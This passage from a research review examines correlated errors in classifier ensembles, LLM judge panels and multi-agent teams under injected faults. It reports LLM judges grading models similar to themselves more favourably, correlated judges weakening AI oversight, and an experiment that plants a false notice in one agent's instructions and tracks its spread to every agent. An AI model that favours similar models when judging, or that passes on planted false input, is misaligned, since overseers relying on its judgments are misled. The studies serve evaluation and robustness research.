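Miller and colleagues offer a theory of why such different models should lie on one line. In their theory, images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift changes the distance between the clouds and their width, and moves their centres in a random direction. Each simple classifier separates the clouds along its own direction, and in so many dimensions a random movement is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to that direction. The movement therefore has little effect on any classifier's accuracy, while the other two changes affect all classifiers by the same factor, which is the slope of the line. Miller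 and colleagues proved that departures from the line shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, provided that the shift is independent of what the classifiers learned.

Real shifts don't always meet this condition. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and has its own staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test images scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not. On CIFAR-10 images with plain random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, against 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The relation can also break when an adversary who knows the models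 chooses the changes. Ensembles reported to be robust against deliberately altered images often proved less robust once other researchers adapted the test to the defence.

### What an ensemble adds to a single network

If accuracy on new images mostly follows from accuracy on ordinary ones, an ensemble may do better on new images simply because it is more accurate everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a way to separate this general gain in accuracy from added robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it, so a model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

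Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, applied this measure to ensembles of four networks and found that they lie on the same line as single networks. With the ImageNetV2 figures above, an ensemble that raises ordinary accuracy from 76% to 78% should raise accuracy on the new images from 64.0% to 66.3%, and a larger single network that reaches 78% should also get 66.3%. So the ensemble is more robust than its own members, but essentially no more robust than a single network of equal ordinary accuracy. Ensembles were also no better calibrated on new images than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary ones.

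Abe and colleagues also compared one matched pair, an ensemble of four small networks and a single much wider network, using the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The ensemble and the wide network both scored 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of its test set. They also helped on much the same images. Their image-by-image improvements over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

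Diversity among an ensemble's members improves its Brier score by a precise amount, because that score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their predictions. If two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble averages the probabilities to 0.7 and scores 0.18, which is lower by 0.08, the variance. Because variance is never negative, an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than its members' average, on familiar or unfamiliar images, whereas a majority vote has no such guarantee. But a single larger network can make the same gain.

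Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles that combined different designs, drawing four networks at random from groups with similar ordinary accuracy. These mixed ensembles had no effective robustness either. Similarly, the coding agents failed on the same inputs although they used different models and languages.

Abe and colleagues' finding is compatible with an earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues that seems to contradict it. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer of a single network and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion, so they argued that size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage. But a wider network does not necessarily perform as well as the ensemble on ordinary images, and Abe and colleagues compared systems that did. They accept that a single network that matches an ensemble can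 be difficult to train, and still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a given design.

Their result is less certain for shifts where networks depart from the line. They tested no case like the new hospital, where networks with equal ordinary accuracy had very different results. Averaging might protect a developer there from picking one of the bad networks, much as voting protected against the worst program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

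A developer who monitors disagreement within an ensemble also learns little beyond what the individual members' uncertainty already shows. Members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual members were equally unsure, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

To forecast accuracy from the line, a developer needs its slope and intercept, and measuring them normally requires correct labels for the new images. Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks, both can be estimated without labels from agreement, which is how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Where accuracy lies on a line, agreement does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The developer can measure agreement on ordinary and new images, fit a line to the results, and use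 it to estimate each network's accuracy on the new images from its known accuracy on ordinary ones.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. It predicts 70.7% for the network with 80% ordinary accuracy, two points above the 68.7% from the accuracy line. A refined version of the method gave these average errors:

| New images | Variation in accuracy that the line accounts for | Average error of the forecast, in points |
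|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 99.8% | 1.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 99.7% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 99.9% | 3.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 73.8% | 5.0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 26.3% | 5.5 |

These are good forecasts of the failure rate, and a developer can judge whether to trust them by checking that the agreement figures lie close to a line. This check correctly flagged the last two sets, but it missed an error of almost four points in the forecast for CIFAR-10.2, where both lines fitted almost perfectly. The method would also fail if a shift led all the networks to the same wrong answer, which is the shared-cause failure that most threatens an ensemble, because agreement would stay high while accuracy fell.

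A developer with an ensemble already has several networks to compare, but finished copies of one design have similar accuracy, so their points are too close together to fit a line reliably. Snapshots saved during training vary more in accuracy. Baek and colleagues used snapshots from a single training run and got average errors of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Artificial and natural changes

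Distorting existing images takes much less work than collecting and labelling new ones, so it would help if robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested whether it does, using 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural changes included new photographs, household objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring frames of a video.

Robustness to artificially altered images mostly did not carry over to new photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to images altered to fool the classifier. Some distortions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than others, but none did so consistently. Ordinary accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on new photographs. So a developer choosing among these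 models would have done well to pick the one with the highest ordinary accuracy and give little weight to robustness scores from artificially altered images.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. People do about equally well on the old and new ImageNet photographs, so the drop comes from a weakness of the networks rather than worse labels. Training on artificially altered images helped more on a later collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where it raised accuracy 11.2 points above the line.

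Ovadia and colleagues' image tests used only artificial changes, so Taori and colleagues' findings limit what those tests can show. Abe and colleagues partly address this limit by including newly collected photographs. An ensemble's advantage carried over to those photographs to the extent that its ordinary accuracy predicted.

### Groups of images that the average hides

Since 2022, several studies have questioned whether the line holds generally. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better in the ordinary test did worse on new inputs, so choosing by the ordinary score would miss the best model for those inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause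 such a reversal.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most important revision in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 networks to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Over all these images, the correlation between the networks' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to search for new images on which this relation reverses, and found a group of 55,000 (77% of the total) with a correlation of −0.60.

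A correlation can be positive overall but negative on most of the images. Suppose the network with the better ordinary score does 2 points worse on 77% of the new images and 15 points better on the other 23%. It still does about 2 points better on average.

Because the procedure looks for reversals, it is expected to find some, and the 77% does not measure how often a better score will come with worse performance in use. The result is still worth taking seriously, because Salaudeen and colleagues checked the correlation on networks not used in the search, and random groups of the same size showed the usual positive relation. The search also found almost no reversals in one collection of drawings and photographs, where the largest group with a clear reversal was 6% of the images.

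The line may also partly reflect the choice of test sets. Classifiers often rely on shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by the daylight in which it is usually photographed, and these fail when the circumstances change. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a new test set exposes harmful shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test sets they examined still show the line, which suggests that these sets don't test for such shortcuts. If so, the near-perfect fits are evidence about mild shifts, but little evidence about a deployment in which a shortcut stops working.

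A classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst often matters more than its average accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines what happens to this worst-group accuracy when the mix of data sources changes along with how common each label is in each source. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, worst-group accuracy in the ordinary test did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change. Five runs are few, but the members of a deep ensemble also differ in their random seeds, so a developer could not safely use the ordinary test to pick the member that would have the highest worst-group accuracy after such a change.

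In the X-ray study, networks with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. Salaudeen and colleagues tested single networks, but Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same relation as single networks on other images. If that also holds for these X-rays, combining networks could raise the average score while making the results for these patients worse.

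## Panels of language models that vote or judge

Language models from different companies differ in design and, at least partly, in training data, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. Some panels of these models answer questions by vote, and some act as judges, grading other models' output in place of people.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. To calculate it, record each voter's answer to a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these records have the same variance v for all n voters, and the average correlation between two voters is r. The share of the panel that is wrong then varies from question to question with a variance of

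v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent voters, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine voters with an average correlation (r) of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent voters. At the same correlation, 32 voters count as 2.2, and no panel can count as more than 1/r, or about 2.3, however large it is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. Kohli's r is the correlation between two judges' right-or-wrong records, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges. In two of the four tasks, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. For these three tasks, 100 people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as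 correct. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

| | Effective votes of nine | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Panel's accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer who assumed the judges' errors were independent would have underestimated the panel's error rate by a factor of roughly 3 to 15. The effective number of votes doesn't predict the error rate either, since it is about two in every row while the error rate ranges from 7% to 28%. That fits Anchan and Sen's proof that panels with the same error rate and correlation can have very different error floors. The effective number of votes is more useful for deciding whether to add a tenth judge. On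 MNLI, five of the nine judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges' errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel was still more reliable when unanimous than when split, since it was wrong on 37% of the questions where the judges disagreed.

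Some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Kohli sorted the MNLI questions into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, and found that this grouping explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. But a question on which people agree can still be hard for most models, and Eckhardt and Lee would count it as hard. The result is therefore better read as evidence that the models share weaknesses that people lack. A comparison with human panels supports this reading. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 human labels for each question, and they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Because the draws were independent, the entire loss relative to ten votes came from differences between questions.

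Using models from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges was only 0.05 higher when they came from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.59. Microsoft pairs newer models from the latter two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in Copilot. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

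The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three tasks and tied with it on MNLI, but a developer needs questions with known answers to identify that judge. A developer without them who picked a judge at random for MNLI could expect an accuracy of 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel's 72.0%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes added almost nothing. For example, weighting each judge by its accuracy, which also requires known answers, raised the panel's MNLI accuracy to only 72.2%.

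A panel with a low effective number of votes can still outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. Using judges from different model families also helped more in that study, with a correlation of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. How a panel compares with its best member depends partly on how far ahead that member is. If three models err independently and are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right only 89% of the time.

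### From nine judges to 32

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same three inference tasks. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's panel of nine. Kohli's correlations would have predicted 2.4 to 2.9 votes for 32 models. That prediction was too high because the larger panel contained different models, and its results imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. A correlation measured on one panel is therefore only a rough guide to the correlation in another, even on the same kind of question.

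The count also depends on what the panel is for. When the goal was to estimate how human opinion divides, for example that 60 people in 100 would call a comment acceptable, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random. Li and colleagues also measured the number of different error patterns in the panel, and found 4.2 to 6.5. On MNLI, panels with more varied errors nearly always matched human opinion better (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). On AlphaNLI that correlation was between 0.22 and 0.42, because some panels had errors that were both varied and large. A developer who selects for diversity alone can therefore end up with worse judges.

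Selecting judges for individual accuracy alone can also miss the best panel. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven judges on these tasks and on one that asks whether online comments are toxic. The panel of the most accurate individual judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with judges ranked 15th or lower raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors more varied. The strongest judges were redundant, so removing one did little harm. The accuracy gain may not hold on new questions, however, because Li and colleagues picked the replacements from thousands of candidate panels using the same 1,000 questions on which they measured the gain. One percentage point is ten of those questions.

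### When one member has the right answer

A panel's vote can be wrong even when one of its models has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

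Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. On average, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak members may also have contributed, since the lowest-scoring model was right only 57.7% of the time, but they don't explain the result alone. If 15 models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. A vote among only the four or five strongest models might have come closer to the best model's accuracy, but Manrique and colleagues did not report one.

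The 98.4% does little to support their other conclusion, that the models collectively know the answers. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, the share of questions that at least one member gets right is a poor measure of what a large panel knows.

Some of the shared failures came from the test itself. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data, and one contained an answer option that contradicted itself. The faulty answer option is a problem only in the test, but missing documents and recent rulings also occur in legal work, where they would mislead all the models at once.

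The multiple-choice questions ranked single models in almost the same order as 737 questions that required a written answer (rank correlation 0.94), but they made the models look much more reliable. No model's written answers averaged above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. That scale isn't a percentage of correct answers, so it can't be compared directly with the multiple-choice scores, but a separate check found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct.

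In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on practical work. They gave 136 tasks to seven agents, each running a different model with the same tools. Each task was to configure an application so that it would start, stay up and answer requests. The best agent solved 75.0% of the tasks, while 92.6% (126 tasks) were solved by at least one of the seven.

Guessing can't explain this result, since three simple strategies that used no model, such as submitting the files unchanged, solved no tasks. The agents' failures were correlated. All seven failed on ten tasks, whereas independent agents with these success rates would almost certainly have left none unsolved. Part of the 17.6-point gap may come from the extra attempts. Each agent tried each task once, so the results don't show how many more tasks the best agent would have solved in seven tries.

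The two cases differ in whether anyone can check an answer without already knowing it. A person with 15 conflicting answers to a legal question can count them, but counting favours a popular mistake over a correct minority answer, which can be identified only by looking up the law. A server configuration, however, can be tested. Ding and colleagues rebuilt every submission in a clean environment and ran automatic checks that the agents had not seen. A developer with equally good checks could try the agents in turn and keep the first submission that passes. That system would solve all 126 tasks, because it would need only one agent to succeed on each, whereas a vote needs most of them.

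A system with weaker checks would solve fewer tasks. Luo and colleagues' agents detected 61% of their own wrong solutions on average. If a developer's checks caught the same share of faulty submissions, and the best agent went first, the system could recover at most 61% of the gap and would solve no more than about 86% of the tasks. It would accept a faulty submission from the first agent on about a tenth of the tasks. The 92.6% is therefore an upper limit for this set of attempts, and Ding and colleagues did not build a system designed to reach it.

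### Whether correlation carries over to another task

A developer choosing panel members needs to know which models will fail together in use, but can usually measure this only on a benchmark. In Kohli's study, the average correlation for the same nine judges stayed between 0.33 and 0.44 on four tasks. It therefore carried over fairly well from task to task, although all four tasks asked for a choice between two or three fixed options. The advantage of mixing families varied proportionally more, from 0.05 on MNLI to 0.11 on RewardBench.

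Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models in three settings. Two were public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions, on which they measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These baselines are low because exam writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even models whose only shared weakness was a tendency to choose plausible answers would exceed them.

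In the third setting, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of these pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because any quirk in the human rating becomes part of every model's measured error. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, the count of different error patterns fell from 4.2 to about 3.4 when the reference was five human labels per MNLI question instead of 100, although the models' answers had not changed.

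Kim and colleagues did not compare individual pairs of models across the three settings, so their study does not show whether two models that miss the same exam questions also misjudge the same résumés. They did find that more accurate models had more correlated errors in all three settings, and that models from the same company had more correlated errors on both leaderboards. On the résumés, the estimated effect of a shared company was about as large as on HELM, but with only 190 pairs of models it could be due to chance. Accuracy is therefore the safer predictor of correlated errors, which suggests that the models a developer most wants on a panel are the most likely to fail together.

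The résumé ratings also show that correlation between models can matter even when nobody combines them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is not a rate of wrongful rejection. But for an applicant turned down by one employer, having 19 others to apply to helped much less than it would have with independent rankings.

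In *Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) had already reported a related pattern among commercial services. For some people and inputs, every available service was wrong, so switching to another provider would not have helped.

### Stronger models and similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one for multiple-choice questions:

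κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose both models give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.8. Unrelated models would then agree on the right answer with a probability of 0.64 and on a wrong one with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.013, so expected agreement is 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike the correlations behind the effective number of votes, κ distinguishes two models that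 make the same mistake from two that make different ones.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two large collections of questions, κ rose clearly with accuracy. They found κ only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Errors in the answer key could partly explain why stronger models' mistakes are more correlated. Suppose that 3% of the questions have a wrong official answer and that every model answers them correctly. Those questions would account for 7.5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 30% of the errors of one that scores 90%. Stronger models would then appear to make more similar mistakes without sharing any weakness. This part of the correlation would disappear in deployment, where there is no answer key.

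More recent evidence tends to support Goel and colleagues' finding, but only indirectly. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, and the smaller number of judges explains only about a third of that drop. Li and colleagues' strongest judges were so redundant that much weaker ones could replace them. In the Colombian test, the four strongest models gave the most similar answers even though they came from four companies, but accurate models will agree on the right answers anyway. None of these studies measures whether newer models are more alike than older ones were.

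Similarity also affects the marks that judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). Among models of equal accuracy, all nine judges tended to favour those more similar to themselves.

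### Forecasting shared errors from chat replies

Measuring shared errors directly requires questions with known answers, ideally similar to those the panel will be given. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether ordinary chat replies could be used instead in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected repeated replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used only these replies to predict which pairs of models would share wrong answers on ten benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science.

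They started by compressing the replies, as one would compress a file to save space. If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two replies compress to 400 bytes each and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.75. It would be about 1 if they shared no patterns, because they would then compress to about 800 bytes together, and close to 0 if they were identical.

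The compression distance between two replies can also be small because they have the same length or use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the characters of every reply 20 times and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of each original distance that was predictable from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects the order of the text, such as shared phrases and structure. Each pair of models' diversity score is the average of this remainder over the 100 prompts. They interpret the score as indicating how differently the two models produce their answers, though it measures only the text of those answers.

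For the benchmarks, each model answered every question five times. Tieman and Markou took the cases where at least one of two models was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance by using the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question cluster on one particular mistake. This correction accounts for tempting wrong options, which Kim and colleagues' baselines ignore.

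Pairs of models with a higher diversity score shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. After allowing for the two models' accuracy and for how much their replies differed in meaning, the average rank correlation between diversity score and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the diversity score was held fixed. Two models that build their text differently are therefore slightly more likely to make a good pair than two that express different opinions in a chat.

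The relation is consistent but weak. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation between pairs that remains after the adjustments, far too little to show that any particular pair is safe. The relation is useful for choosing among many possible panels. On each benchmark, Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 five-model panels that can be formed from the 38 models. Under majority vote, these gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than panels of similar accuracy (for example, about 18 per 100 questions instead of 20) and slightly more correct ones. Some of the avoided errors probably became blanks, because a panel gave no answer unless at least three members agreed.

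This is better evidence of carry-over than Kim and colleagues' study because the score comes from one kind of task and the errors from another. It can help forecast which panels will do better, but not how often they will fail. The forecast also applies to new questions for the same 38 models. Because the comparison is between panels, it doesn't show that a diverse panel beats the best single model. Tieman and Markou left agent tasks to future work. In their tests, every model answered alone, but an agent in a team may receive another agent's mistake as input. A score based on separate replies can't show whether the agent would notice the mistake.

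## Teams of agents with deliberately introduced faults

Researchers test how teams of agents cope with a member's mistakes by introducing faults on purpose (fault injection) and comparing the results with fault-free runs. Several groups have used this method to find which topology (the pattern of who sends messages to whom) makes a team most robust. Their rankings conflict, with hierarchical teams coming first in one comparison and last in another.

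### One wrong message in three teams

Suppose a team has to report how many people a company employs. The right number is 1,200, but one message gives it as 12,000.

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. For example, a researcher looks up a number, a writer puts it into a report, and an editor corrects the report. If the researcher sends the wrong number, the writer and the editor have no other figure to compare it with, so the mistake will probably reach the reader.

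In a flat team, all the agents exchange messages with one another. The editor sees the researcher's source as well as the writer's draft, and may notice the extra zero. But the wrong number also reaches every agent at once. If the writer repeats it, the editor receives it from two agents and may treat the repetition as confirmation.

In a hierarchical team, a lead agent assigns the work and decides on the result. If the lead separately asks two research agents for the same figure about a company and gets 1,200 from one and 12,000 from the other, it can tell that at least one is wrong. This check depends on doing the work twice, so a lead with only one researcher doesn't have it. It also fails if the lead names the wrong company, because both researchers then return the same wrong number.

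### A faulty worker

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that hierarchical teams were the most robust. They tested six published systems, two for each of three team structures. The tasks were to solve 164 short programming problems and 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translate 100 sentences, and choose the better chatbot reply in each of 80 pairs. Two of the systems did only the programming problems. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old.

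In each run of the main experiment, one agent was faulty. The researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Chain | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
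| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss, in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

An ordinary benchmark would not have helped a developer choose among these three topologies. Without faults, they scored within a point of each other on GPT-4o, and the chains scored slightly higher than the others on GPT-3.5.

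The ranking of topologies under faults is less certain than it looks from the averages, because each topology is represented by only two systems, and the systems differ in many ways besides topology. On programming, the only task all six systems did, the hierarchical system MAD lost 8.5 points with GPT-3.5 and altered messages. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2, the same as the chain MetaGPT. The two flat systems lost an average of 31.7 points, and the two chains 29.3. Much of the hierarchical advantage on this task therefore came from MAD. In MAD, two agents debate the same question and a judge decides. The faulty agent was one of the debaters, so the judge could still receive a sound answer from the other.

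In the main experiment, the faulty agent was never the one that delivered the final result. Huang and colleagues also tested faults in agents higher up the hierarchy, which did more damage. On programming, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which sets the engineer's task. AgentVerse answered 28% of the arithmetic questions correctly without faults and 20% when the solver's messages were altered. Also altering the critic's messages lowered accuracy to 14%, while altering the planner's instead of the critic's lowered it to 12%, a difference of one answer out of 50. When the researchers introduced faults by rewriting the agents' instructions instead, accuracy was 14% with a faulty critic but 2% with a faulty planner.

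A chain can also become much more robust without becoming a hierarchy. Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, fell from 76.2 to 43.3 on programming when the researchers rewrote its coder's instructions to introduce faults. With the faulty coder still in place, the score rose to 75.0 after they told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to read and correct all messages. That 31.7-point gain is larger than the average gap between chains and hierarchical teams, so whether agents check each other's work can matter more than how they are arranged.

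### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a very different ranking of team structures in more than 29,000 runs. Their teams did 100 tasks, including running an online shop, repairing software and office work. The agents ran on three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen. The researchers introduced faults only into the messages between agents, which could arrive incomplete, altered, out of date, late or not at all. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, chains in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Chains and hierarchical teams also failed in about 97% of the cases where the same run without a fault had succeeded, so difficult tasks don't explain their low success rates.

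Despite their similar names, the teams differ from those of Huang and colleagues. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. The flat team is the same chain, except that a copy of the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the task to a single worker and gets the evidence back. The supervisor has no second answer to compare, so the team lacks the feature that protected MAD.

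Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence as it left the worker but, by design, not the copy sent by the direct route. The flat team succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the chain when the main message was lost at this point, and 42.3 points more often when it was altered. The difference was less than one point when the fault occurred earlier, in the request to the worker or in the information its tools returned, and both routes then depended on the same damaged information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also attributes the flat team's advantage to the alternative path.

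The size of the advantage therefore depends on which faults the experimenters choose. In a second comparison by Zhou and colleagues, only two of the five kinds of fault affected the evidence handoff. The flat team's gain over the chain averaged about 22 points across all five, compared with 50 in the main experiment.

The scoring probably lowered the success rates too. On some tasks, a run counted as a success only if the deciding agent had received the expected evidence. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required items, and the run counted as a failure even though the team's answer was correct. This rule makes sense where someone has to be able to justify the answer later, but a user who only wants the answer would have seen fewer failures.

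That run was also a silent failure, since nothing signalled a problem at the time. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its content was altered, but zero when the evidence was lost altogether. It is much easier for a verifier to notice that an expected message hasn't arrived than that a readable one is incomplete.

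The second route did little to reduce silent failures. In the runs with complete records, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in chains to 32.1% in flat teams, but the rate of silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. About half of the flat teams' failures were therefore silent, compared with fewer than one in five of the chains' failures, so a developer who switched to the flat design would have to look harder for the failures that remained.

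### Errors that spread and facts that disappear

Extra routes between agents can also spread mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six popular frameworks they tested, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer. It moved through chains one agent at a time, but it reached almost every agent by the third step in teams where all agents talk to each other.

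Their model of this process resembles models of infectious disease. In each round, the chance that an agent newly adopts the error is

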